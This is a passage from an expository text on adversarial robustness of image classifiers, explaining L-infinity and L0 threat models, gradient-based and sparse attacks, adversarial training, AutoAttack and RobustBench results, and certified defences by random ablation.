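The budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 in the experiments above limit the L-infinity distance, the largest change to any single value in an image. Suppose an image x has d values, each between 0 and 1. The attacker may submit any image x + δ for which

|δᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1, for every value i.

The second condition keeps the result a valid picture. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can change a stored brightness of 100 to any value from 92 to 108. A stored brightness of 252 can only become a value from 244 to 255, because 255 is the largest number the file can store.

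The limit on each value is the same whatever the attacker does to the others, so the permitted images fill a box around the original. With two values, the box would be a square. A CIFAR-10 photo has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total, so its box has 3,072 dimensions. If no value is near the end of its range, the attacker can set each one to any of 17 whole-number brightness levels, which gives about 10^3,780 possible images. That is too many to try, so an attack needs an efficient way to search the box.

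At the corners of the box, every value has moved by the full ε. A corner of the 8/255 box on CIFAR-10 is a Euclidean distance of 1.74 from the original, whereas tests that use Euclidean distance on the same photos often allow only 0.5. Neither set of images contains the other. A picture with one value changed by 0.4 is within the Euclidean limit but outside the box, while the box allows a much larger total change if the attacker spreads it over the whole picture.

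### Where 8/255 and 4/255 come from

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave a reason for measuring changes with the L-infinity norm. A file that stores each value in 255 steps discards anything finer, so a classifier should not treat two images differently if all their values differ by less than one step. This argument supports a budget of about 1/255. The usual budgets are larger, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and rest on the looser idea that a person would see the same thing in both images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) said that they wanted the set of permitted changes to capture perceptual similarity, and that the field needed more comprehensive notions of it.

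Mądry and colleagues also pointed out that the allowed change cannot usefully exceed 0.5, because an attacker with more than that can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly. Researchers commonly use 0.3 on MNIST, which is not far below. This works because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or background, and people can still read the digits after such a change.

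Robust accuracy depends heavily on the budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small network design trained on adversarial examples had a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 47% at 8/255, 33% at 12/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255. Random guessing would give 10%.

### Many small changes add up

After the ostrich pictures, many researchers suspected that neural networks were vulnerable because they are so strongly non-linear. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that linear behaviour is enough, provided that the input has many values. Take a linear score, a weighted sum of the inputs:

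s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

The worst change works as it did for the linear road-sign classifier. The attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative, so that δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ), and the score rises by

ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

No other image in the box raises it further, as long as none of the values reaches the end of its range.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 photo's 3,072 inputs all have weights of size 0.05, some positive and some negative, and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.0314. The worst change moves the score by 3,072 × 0.05 × 0.0314, or about 4.8. If the attacker instead chose each sign by coin toss, most of the effects would cancel out, and the score would typically move by 0.05 × 0.0314 × √3,072, or about 0.09. Both changes move every value by exactly 8 brightness steps, but the worst change has about 55 times the effect of the typical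 random one.

Suppose the score is the correct class's lead over its only rival, measured in logits. A lead of 4.8 gives the correct class a probability of 99.2%. The random change would typically leave that probability at or above 99.1%, while the computed change would lower it to 50%. This is why Szegedy and colleagues found heavy random noise much less harmful than computed changes a fraction of its size.

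The limit ε doesn't depend on the number of inputs, but the sum of the weights' sizes can grow with it. With d inputs and an average weight of size m, the attacker can change the output by at most εmd. A larger image therefore lets the attacker change the output more, unless the weights shrink in proportion.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested the argument on a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of the unaltered digits wrong. When they shifted each pixel by ε = 0.25, using the signs of the classifier's weights to choose the direction, it got 99% wrong.

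### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network has no single list of weights from pixels to score, but its gradient plays the same role near a given image. The attacker treats the loss as if it were linear throughout the box and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Here ∇ₓL(x, y) is the gradient of the loss on the correct label y with respect to the pixel values. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient computation per image, whereas the method that produced the ostrich pictures had to solve an optimisation problem for each one.

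They expected it to work because designers make networks nearly linear on purpose. Many networks use rectified linear units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. These units make training easier, but they can also make a straight-line approximation accurate over a useful distance.

Their best-known example is a photo of a panda. GoogLeNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They added a change with ε = 0.007, which is about one brightness step on the scale GoogLeNet uses for its inputs. The changed picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

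The method also worked on whole test sets, not just the panda image. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised a neural network's error rate to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. Rejecting low-confidence answers would have caught few of these errors.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the method finds the most damaging image in the box. For a network, it only approximates that image, because the gradient changes as the image moves away from its starting point. A direction that raises the loss at first may lower it farther out, and a single large step can't adjust for this.

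### Projected gradient descent

The natural fix is to take many small steps, recomputing the gradient at each one. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). Against a known classifier, it works as follows.

1. Start from a random image inside the box.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small step α, upwards if its entry in the gradient is positive and downwards if it is negative.
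4. If a value has left its permitted range, set it to the nearest end of that range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. If there is computing time left, start again from another random image and keep the most damaging result.

In symbols, one round is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) ),

where Π stands for step 4, the projection. In general, projection means moving to the nearest permitted point. For a box this is just clipping each value separately, and this simplicity is one practical attraction of the L-infinity threat model.

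If a pixel value is originally 100 and the budget is 8, the attack must keep it between 92 and 108. With a step of 2, a random start might put the value at 105. The first gradient is positive, so the value rises to 107. The second is also positive, which would take the value to 109, so it is clipped to 108. By the third round the other pixels have changed and the gradient for this one has turned negative, so the value falls to 106. The fast gradient sign method would have moved the value to 108 or 92 in a single step.

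Despite its name, projected gradient descent (PGD) increases the loss here, because the attacker wants the model to do worse. It can stop at a local maximum when a higher one exists elsewhere. To test for this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points in the box around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The searches ended at many different local maxima, far apart from each other but with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it. Their experiments could not rule out an isolated higher maximum that gradient searches seldom reach.

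### Training on the worst image found

A developer who can find damaging images can train on them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained a network on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on fast-gradient images, which they recomputed as the network changed. Its error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% on fast-gradient images, as one would expect if random signs mostly cancel.

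Mądry and colleagues turned this into a general principle. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for the weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of the average, over training images (x, y), of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximization and the defender solves the outer minimization. The developer runs PGD on each image in a training batch, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and repeats this with the next batch, attacking the updated network. Danskin's theorem, a classical result for smooth functions, implies that the gradient at the worst image gives a direction for lowering the worst-case loss. Neural networks with rectified linear units are not smooth enough for the theorem to apply exactly, and PGD finds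 the worst image only approximately, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

If the formula's true inner maximum is small enough for an image, no image in the box around it can fool the classifier, whatever method the attacker uses. But PGD gives only a lower bound on that maximum, so adversarial training provides good evidence of robustness but doesn't prove it.

The choice of inner attack affects how robust the network becomes. When Mądry and colleagues trained on fast-gradient images with a large budget, the network fitted the narrow set of images that this method produces and had no resistance to PGD. Network size also matters, because a robust classifier has to separate the boxes around the training images rather than just the images themselves, which takes a more complicated boundary. Small networks that Mądry's group trained against PGD sometimes put every image in the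 same class.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues' larger network got 87.3% of unaltered photos right, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. It got 56.1% right against the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, but it fell sharply just beyond the budget used in training. They called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

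### Defences that only hid the gradient

Adversarial training is slow and reduces accuracy, so other researchers looked for defences without these drawbacks, and for a time seemed to find many. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences, accepted at a leading machine-learning conference for 2018, that claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven of them worked by depriving the attacker of a useful gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the perturbation limits set in the defences' own papers.

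One of the six, thermometer encoding, started from the linear argument. It replaces each pixel value with a row of yes-or-no answers to whether the value is above 0.1, above 0.2 and so on. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. This was meant to break up the network's linear response to small changes. A tiny change in the pixel usually changes none of the answers, so the encoding has no useful gradient for PGD to follow.

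The attackers ran the defence unchanged when computing the output, but replaced the step that had no useful gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step returns something close to the original image, the attacker can treat it as doing nothing when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many iterations. Without adversarial training, thermometer encoding had 0% accuracy against this attack on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Other defences changed the image randomly before classifying it, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws.

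Two of the defences did not rely on hidden gradients. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack. A variant of adversarial training that takes less computation kept 15% when the attacker could change each pixel by only half as much.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed signs that a test has failed because the search got stuck. A larger box contains the smaller one, so raising ε should raise the attacker's success. With no limit on ε, the attacker can replace the entire picture, so accuracy should fall to zero. PGD should do at least as well as a single step, and an attacker who sees the gradient should do at least as well as one who does not. Random sampling should not find errors that PGD misses. These checks are useful because they can be run without knowing how the defence works, but a defence can pass them all and still fall to a better attack.

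### AutoAttack

Many of the weak tests did use PGD. Croce and Hein found two common reasons it failed even when used in good faith. One was the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when logits are large, and the other was the fixed step size. Long steps keep overshooting the loss maxima, short ones may not get far enough, and the best size differs from model to model.

Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far. The new loss seems to have mattered more than the new step-size schedule. Averaged over the L-infinity models they tested, the best fixed-step PGD left a robust accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with their rescaled margin loss.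 Switching to Auto-PGD lowered these figures by only another one or two points.

Croce and Hein then combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack, which leaves its users nothing to tune:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, untargeted.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted margin loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
- A targeted version of the FAB attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label rather than for the highest loss within a fixed box.
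- Square Attack, which ignores gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

An image counts against the classifier if any of the four attacks gets it misclassified. The variety turned out to be necessary. One CIFAR-10 classifier had 89.5% accuracy against cross-entropy Auto-PGD but 0% against the targeted version. Another resisted FAB on every photo it had classified correctly, but Square Attack, a black-box attack, reduced its accuracy to 20.4%. None of the white-box attacks reduced it that far, so the classifier's gradients were evidently misleading. Together the four attacks reduced its accuracy to 18.5%, compared with the 52.4% reported in its paper.

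Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers and got a lower robust accuracy than reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight, and one MNIST model fell from 64% to zero. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its original test had used 180 restarts. The robust accuracy of the network from Mądry and colleagues fell three points to 44.04%.

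An attack can only set an upper limit on a model's robust accuracy. For one MNIST model, AutoAttack measured 93.96% and a mathematical proof showed that the true figure was at least 93.32%, so a stronger attack could have lowered the measurement by at most 0.64 percentage points. Such a check was seldom possible on CIFAR-10 when Croce and Hein wrote, because methods that come with proofs could not compete with adversarial training at large budgets. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence because it had worked reliably on all the models they tried and needed fairly little computation. They did not present it as the ultimate attack.

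The test became the basis of a public leaderboard, RobustBench (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*). Its maintainers accept only certain kinds of model because, they argue, attacks tailored to each defence take too long and cannot be standardised. Researchers still use the test. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for instance, selected ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench by their AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255.

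### Robust accuracy in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the results of 186 models from RobustBench in July 2026. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the leader was an adversarially trained network with the post-training step from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). The underlying CIFAR-10 network came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The table shows CIFAR-10 results over time under AutoAttack at 8/255, in per cent.

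| Classifier | Unaltered photos | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| RobustBench leader in late 2020 | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| Amini and colleagues, 2024 | 93.6 | 75.28 |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 percentage points in roughly the first three years and by about nine in the next three and a half. Bunzel noted that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. Out of 100 photos, the current leader misclassifies about 6 before any attack and another 18 under AutoAttack, and it still classifies 75 correctly.

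On ImageNet at 4/255, the leading model classifies 78.80% of photos correctly when they are unaltered and 62.12% under attack. A 2019 model that Croce and Hein tested classified 27.6% correctly under attack. CIFAR-100 is much harder than CIFAR-10 because it has 100 classes instead of ten, and the best robust accuracy on it is 44.78% at 8/255.

Amini and colleagues add a step after training. They measure the average of each internal signal over the training images and how widely it varies, then replace any signal close to its average with the average and leave larger deviations alone. They reason that small deviations carry little information about the picture but can be exploited by an attacker. This raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. However, the replaced signals also pass no gradient back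 to an attacker, which can make the network look more robust than it is. Testing with Square Attack offers some protection against this error, but the last two or three points deserve more caution than those gained from adversarial training.

These models are less accurate on ordinary photos than the best classifiers without a defence, which get 99.5% right on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. The leading robust models are 5.9 and 12.2 points lower, respectively. Part of the ImageNet gap is unrelated to robustness, because the best ordinary classifiers may use far larger collections of training images, while 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models use no extra data. Bunzel therefore also compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same design, and found an average gap of 8.5 points on ImageNet and 7.6 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figure is more reliable, because for more than half of the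 CIFAR-10 models Bunzel had to use a similar design instead.

### What more data and larger networks can buy

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reported 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, almost nine points above the ImageNet leader. They trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion web images. The largest adversarially trained networks before it had about 200 million parameters. Most web images have no class label, so they trained the network to match each attacked image with its caption.

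To reduce the computation, they did most of the training with one-step attacks on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, then finished with a short period of three-step attacks on full-size images. In a trial on a smaller network, shrinking the images cut computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by two points. The final three-step stage was enough to restore resistance to a 20-step PGD test, even though Mądry and colleagues had warned against training with one-step attacks.

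The effect of scale without adversarial training is less certain. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold larger model lowered it by 13.4%. But the attacks were random perturbations, masks, image corruptions and style changes. None used gradients to search the L-infinity box, so the study does not show that a large model without adversarial training would resist PGD.

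Bartoldson and colleagues tried to work out how far adversarial training could go on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images each, and fitted a formula of the kind that language-model developers use to plan training runs:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants they estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not. E is smaller when the artificial images are more realistic. The formula helped find better training settings. With the same computation as the previous record holder, a network less than a third of its size scored about a point higher, and a larger run gave the 73.71% in the table.

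Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, which they equated to 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. This estimate assumes today's training methods, so a better method could change it. It could also be wrong because it extends the curve far beyond the largest run, which used a little over 10^21 operations.

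People may not do much better than 90% either. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked photos that their best network got wrong. Assuming they would have got all the others right, their average accuracy over the whole test set was 90.5%. They made mistakes because some of the altered photos no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Three people are a small sample, and the photos had been altered to fool one particular network, but their score matches the level at which the fitted curve flattens out.

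## Changing a few pixels a lot: the L0 threat model

The L-infinity box lets an attacker change every pixel, but none of them by much. The L0 threat model limits how many pixels the attacker may change and leaves the size of each change free. The L0 distance between two images is the number of positions at which they differ. An attacker with a budget of k may submit any image x + δ for which

‖δ‖₀ ≤ k and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1, for every value i.

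With k = 20, an attacker can turn 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 photo from black to white but must leave the other 1,004 unchanged.

This count is not a true norm, although researchers often call it the "L0 norm". A norm must double when every change doubles, but darkening one pixel by 20 brightness steps instead of 10 leaves the L0 distance at 1.

The L0 distance between colour images can count either changed pixels or changed colour values. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, treating a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs. Others count colour values, so changing one pixel can count as three changes. An attacker allowed to change 60 colour values could change one value in each of 60 pixels, while an attacker limited to 20 pixels could change up to 60 values but only within those 20 pixels. Carlini and Wagner saw no point in a threat model where an attacker can change one colour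 of a pixel but not another. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) and most recent work also count pixels.

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) illustrates the allowed set with an image of three grey pixels, which is a point in three-dimensional space. An attacker who may change one pixel can move along any of three perpendicular lines through that point, and one who may change two can move within any of three planes. The L-infinity box around the same point is a small cube. The L0 set therefore reaches much further from the original, but only in a few directions. Turning 20 colour pixels from black to white moves an image a Euclidean distance of 7.7, while a corner of the 8/255 L-infinity box on CIFAR-10 is 1.74 from the original.

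### Why the search is hard

The attacker has to decide which pixels to change as well as how. A CIFAR-10 photo has 1,024 pixels, and there are

1,024 × 1,023 × 1,022 / 6 = 178,433,024

ways to choose three of them. Even an attacker who uses only extreme colours, with red, green and blue each at its minimum or maximum, has eight options per pixel and so about 91 billion images to try. For 20 pixels there are about 5 × 10^41 sets of positions, before any choice of colour.

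Plain gradient steps do not fit this problem well. The L0 distance jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a pixel changes at all and then stays at 1, so it has no useful slope for choosing which changes to drop. The set of allowed images is also not convex, as Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) point out in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*. If k = 1, a copy of the photo with one pixel whitened and a copy with a different pixel blackened are both allowed, but the image halfway between them has two changed pixels and is not. In the L-infinity box, the image halfway between two allowed images is always allowed. An attacker can still take an ordinary PGD step and then undo all but the k largest changes, but Zhong and Liu report that this tends to get stuck at a local maximum.

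Limiting the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes, avoids the problem by giving the closest convex set. It does not guarantee sparse changes, because an attacker can stay within the limit by making many small ones.

The gradient is also less reliable here. It describes the effect of a small change in a pixel's value, and going from black to white is the largest change possible. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared the predicted effect of changing one more pixel with the true effect. The correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist attacks, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet classifiers.

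An attacker can still do far better than trying sets at random. Suppose 50 of the 1,024 pixels are helpful, the attacker may change 20, and the label flips once ten of the 20 are helpful ones. According to the same paper, an attacker who keeps drawing fresh sets succeeds at most about once in 70 million tries. An attacker who swaps one pixel at a time, keeping a swap only if it moves the loss the right way, needs about 300 steps. This calculation assumes the pixels' effects add up, which was close to true in the paper's measurements.

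### The saliency-map attack

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, by Papernot and colleagues, introduced the saliency-map attack, the first well-known L0 attack on neural networks. The attack is targeted and white-box, and the paper demonstrates it on a classifier of handwritten digits.

1. Compute the derivative of each class's output with respect to each input. For 784 pixels and ten digits this gives a table of 7,840 numbers.
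2. For each pixel, let a be the derivative of the target class and b the sum of the derivatives of all the other classes. If a is positive and b is negative, brightening the pixel helps the target and hurts its rivals, and the pixel's saliency score is a × |b|. Otherwise the score is 0.
3. Change the pixels with the best score as far as they will go. On these digits, that means setting them to full brightness.
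4. Remove those pixels from the search, since they cannot go any further.
5. Repeat from step 1 with the altered image until the classifier outputs the target label or the budget runs out.

Few single pixels pass the test in step 2, so Papernot and colleagues scored pairs of pixels. In their example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each fails the test alone, but together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which gives a high score of 26.55. They also took the derivatives from the logits, because the softmax formula produced extreme values that made the scores less accurate.

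They trained a network on 60,000 MNIST digits, then tried to turn each of 30,000 digit images into each of the other nine digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. The attack could change at most 14.5% of the pixels. It succeeded in 97.10% of attempts, and the successful images differed from their originals in 4.02% of pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. A version that darkened pixels instead of brightening them succeeded only 64.7% of the time. The digits 1 and 7 were the hardest targets, perhaps because it is hard to make a thin digit by adding ink.

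The attack never reverses a change, so a pixel that looked useful early on stays changed even if later changes make it unnecessary. Scoring pairs also takes a lot of computation. Carlini and Wagner estimated that one step on a 299 by 299 colour image would take about 2^36 (69 billion) operations, and they could not run the attack on ImageNet. When they stopped scoring pairs, its success rate fell dramatically.

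### Freezing the least useful pixels

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack works in the opposite direction, starting with every pixel open to change and ruling pixels out one by one.

The L0 attack first runs the Euclidean attack, which finds a small change spread over the whole image that produces the target label. For each pixel, it then multiplies the size of the change by the gradient of the objective to estimate how much that pixel contributed to the error. It restores the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value, freezes it, and runs the Euclidean attack again on the rest. When the Euclidean attack can no longer find an adversarial example, the L0 attack returns the last one found. Each round starts from the previous solution, which saves much computation. Choosing which pixel to freeze by the size of its change alone led to about one and a half times as many changed pixels.

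The result is a set from which the attack could not remove another pixel, though a smaller set may exist. When Carlini and Wagner ran the saliency-map attack on MNIST with random targets, it changed 56 pixels on average, compared with 16 for their new attack. On CIFAR-10 the averages were 58 and 13. Papernot and colleagues had reported an average of 32 for the saliency-map attack on MNIST, but they used a different network, and Carlini and Wagner counted a success however many pixels it took.

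Defensive distillation, which had stopped the saliency-map attack, made little difference to this one. The average number of changed pixels on MNIST rose only from 16 to 19.

### One pixel

Su and colleagues tested the smallest possible budget, a single pixel. Their attack is black-box because it needs only the classifier's output probabilities. Each candidate change consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour. The attack searches by differential evolution, starting with 400 random candidates and making each new one by combining three old ones. A new candidate replaces its predecessor if it gives the target class a higher probability. The search runs for up to 100 rounds.

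The usually cited success rates, 63.5% to 72.9% on three networks, come from a version of the CIFAR-10 test images that the competition site Kaggle had blurred, rotated or sprinkled with bad pixels. That version also included photos that the networks already misclassified. Trying 100 random pixel changes per photo succeeded on 49.7% and 41.7% of those images for two of the networks, so many of the photos must have been close to a change of label before the attack. On the original test set, using only photos that the networks classified correctly, changing one pixel changed the label of 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4%. Targeted attacks succeeded 3.6% to 6.0% of the time. On ImageNet, Su and colleagues changed the label of 16% of 150 photos for a version of AlexNet that classified only 57% of ordinary photos correctly.

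The attack is costly for an outsider, since it needed between 12,400 and 20,000 queries per image on average on the small photos.

The linear explanation of adversarial examples is that many tiny changes add up. Su and colleagues argued that this accumulation may not be necessary, since changing a single pixel can be enough. Their result shows that some photos are vulnerable to such a change, but these were a minority of the clean test set, while attacks that spread their changes over the whole image succeed almost every time. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) adds that a network can be vulnerable to one kind of attack and not to the other.

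### Newer sparse attacks

Later researchers had to find errors in defended networks, where the older methods often fail. The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) starts from an image that the network already labels differently from the original photo, and moves along the boundary between the two labels towards the original. Against the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, it changed a median of 56 pixels, compared with 179 for the saliency-map attack. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 network, the median was seven colour values out of 3,072.

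Zhong and Liu's attack, Sparse-PGD, splits the change into two parts. The first is a new colour for each pixel, which the attack improves with ordinary PGD steps. The second is a mask that marks the k pixels to change. Because the attack cannot adjust a yes-or-no mask gradually, it keeps a continuous score for each pixel, updates the scores using the gradient, and marks the k pixels with the highest scores. If the mask stays the same for three rounds without success, the attack draws new random scores.

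Sparse-AutoAttack combines two variants of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS, a black-box random search. Sparse-RS randomly swaps which pixels it alters, gives them random extreme colours and keeps the changes that help the attack. The combination matters most for networks trained against Sparse-PGD. In the 2026 tests, one of these networks kept about 75% accuracy against Sparse-PGD but only 35% against Sparse-RS, a familiar sign that its gradients are misleading.

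The attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* merges the two approaches. At each step it uses the gradient to choose pixels that are likely to be worth adding or dropping, and sets each new pixel to the extreme colour that the gradient's sign suggests. It then runs the classifier and keeps the swap only if the true loss improves. A version that kept every swap was weaker, leaving 9 to 29 percentage points more images correctly classified. In 17 of 18 main tests, the new attack was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack or within one point of it, with less than half the maximum computation.

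### Does L-infinity robustness carry over?

A linear classifier shows why robustness under L-infinity need not imply robustness under L0. The score from the previous section has 3,072 weights of size 0.05, which add up to 153.6, so the worst change within 8/255 moves it by about 4.8. An attacker who may change 20 pixels controls 60 values and can move the score by at most 60 × 0.05 = 3. Now suppose the same total weight sits on only 20 pixels, so that each of their 60 values has a weight of 2.56. The L-infinity attacker can still move the score by about 4.8, but the L0 attacker can now move it by up to 153.6. Both classifiers are equally robust under L-infinity, but the second is much easier to fool by changing a few pixels.

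Measurements on real networks are consistent with this. The table gives Zhong and Liu's results on CIFAR-10, as percentages, when sparse-AutoAttack is allowed to change up to 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels.

| How the network was trained | Unaltered photos | 20 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.9 | 0.0 |
| Against L-infinity changes of 8/255 (four networks) | 84.6–92.4 | 5.3–6.7 |
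| Against Euclidean changes of 0.5 (four networks) | 89.8–95.2 | 4.9–14.1 |
| Against L1 changes of 12 (two networks) | 76.2–80.7 | 16.8–16.9 |
| Against an early sparse attack, PGD₀ (two networks) | 77.5–90.0 | 2.4–4.5 |
| Against Sparse-PGD | 84.5 | 36.2 |
| Against Sparse-PGD, with a loss that also rewards ordinary accuracy | 89.8 | 61.7 |

L-infinity training helps a little. In the 2026 tests, an ordinary network kept 6.0% accuracy when the attacker could change five pixels, and a network of the same design trained against L-infinity changes kept 4.6% at 20 pixels. The attacker needed roughly four times as many pixels to do about the same damage, though 20 pixels are still only 2% of the photo. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) similarly found that attacks on adversarially trained networks generally have to change more values.

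On ImageNet, architecture also seems to matter. With 50 of 50,176 pixels changed, three adversarially trained convolutional networks kept between 4.0% and 7.7% accuracy, not much more than the 3.3% of an undefended one. An adversarially trained image transformer kept 26.4%.

### Training against sparse changes

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) adapted adversarial training to the L0 budget using PGD₀, which takes a gradient step and then undoes all but the largest changes. PGD₀ is a weak attack, and networks trained to resist it fell below 5% accuracy against sparse-AutoAttack, as the table shows.

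Sparse-PGD made better training possible because it finds damaging changes in only 20 steps. Zhong and Liu made the networks more robust by training with a larger pixel budget than they used for testing. The new 2026 attack has since lowered the two figures slightly, to 34.8% and 58.0% on a sample of 2,000 photos.

Training with 20 attack steps for every batch of photos is slow, and shortcuts are riskier under L0 than under L-infinity. When Zhong and colleagues cut the 20 steps to one, the robust accuracy of the simpler method fell from 36.2% to 0.0%. One network trained this way classified 77.5% of unaltered photos correctly and 90.4% of photos altered by its own one-step training attack, so it had learned to recognise the attack rather than resist it. Mądry and colleagues had seen similar overfitting with L-infinity changes, where the usual cause is a poorly chosen size of change. Zhong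 and colleagues traced the L0 failure to poorly chosen pixels, so adjusting the size does not help much. They also showed that the training loss is more jagged under L0. Replacing hard labels with softer ones and using a loss that balances ordinary and robust accuracy made the loss smoother and closed much of the gap to 20-step training.

A defender can also try to detect altered images instead of classifying them correctly. *USAD* (2026) tested a statistical detector on Sparse-PGD images with 10 to 100 changed pixels and detected them with a power of 1.000, while keeping false alarms within a set limit. But Sparse-PGD searches only for changes that fool the classifier, and an attacker who knew about the detector would look for changes that also get past it.

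### Guarantees from random ablation

A fairly simple method can prove a lower limit on a network's robustness to sparse changes, which no attack can do. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, keep a small random selection of an image's pixels, blank out the rest, and run a network on what is left to get a label. They repeat this many times and output the label with the most votes. An altered pixel can affect a vote only if it is among the pixels kept for that vote.

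Suppose that each vote sees 40 of an MNIST digit's 784 pixels and the attacker changes eight. The chance that a selection misses all eight is

(744/784) × (743/783) × … × (737/777) ≈ 0.66,

so the attacker can influence at most about 34% of the votes. If 85% of votes on the original image are for "7", at least 50% are still for "7" after any change to any eight pixels, and the label stays the same. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker searches. Since a computer can only sample the votes, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, not with certainty.

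Researchers compare such defences by their median certified radius, the largest number of changed pixels at which at least half of the test images are still provably classified correctly. Levine and Feizi reached 8 pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet, compared with 4 and 1 for an earlier method that adds random noise. Attacks on their MNIST classifier needed a median of 31 pixels, so its true median robustness is between 8 and 31. The defence lowered the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images by about 2.3%.

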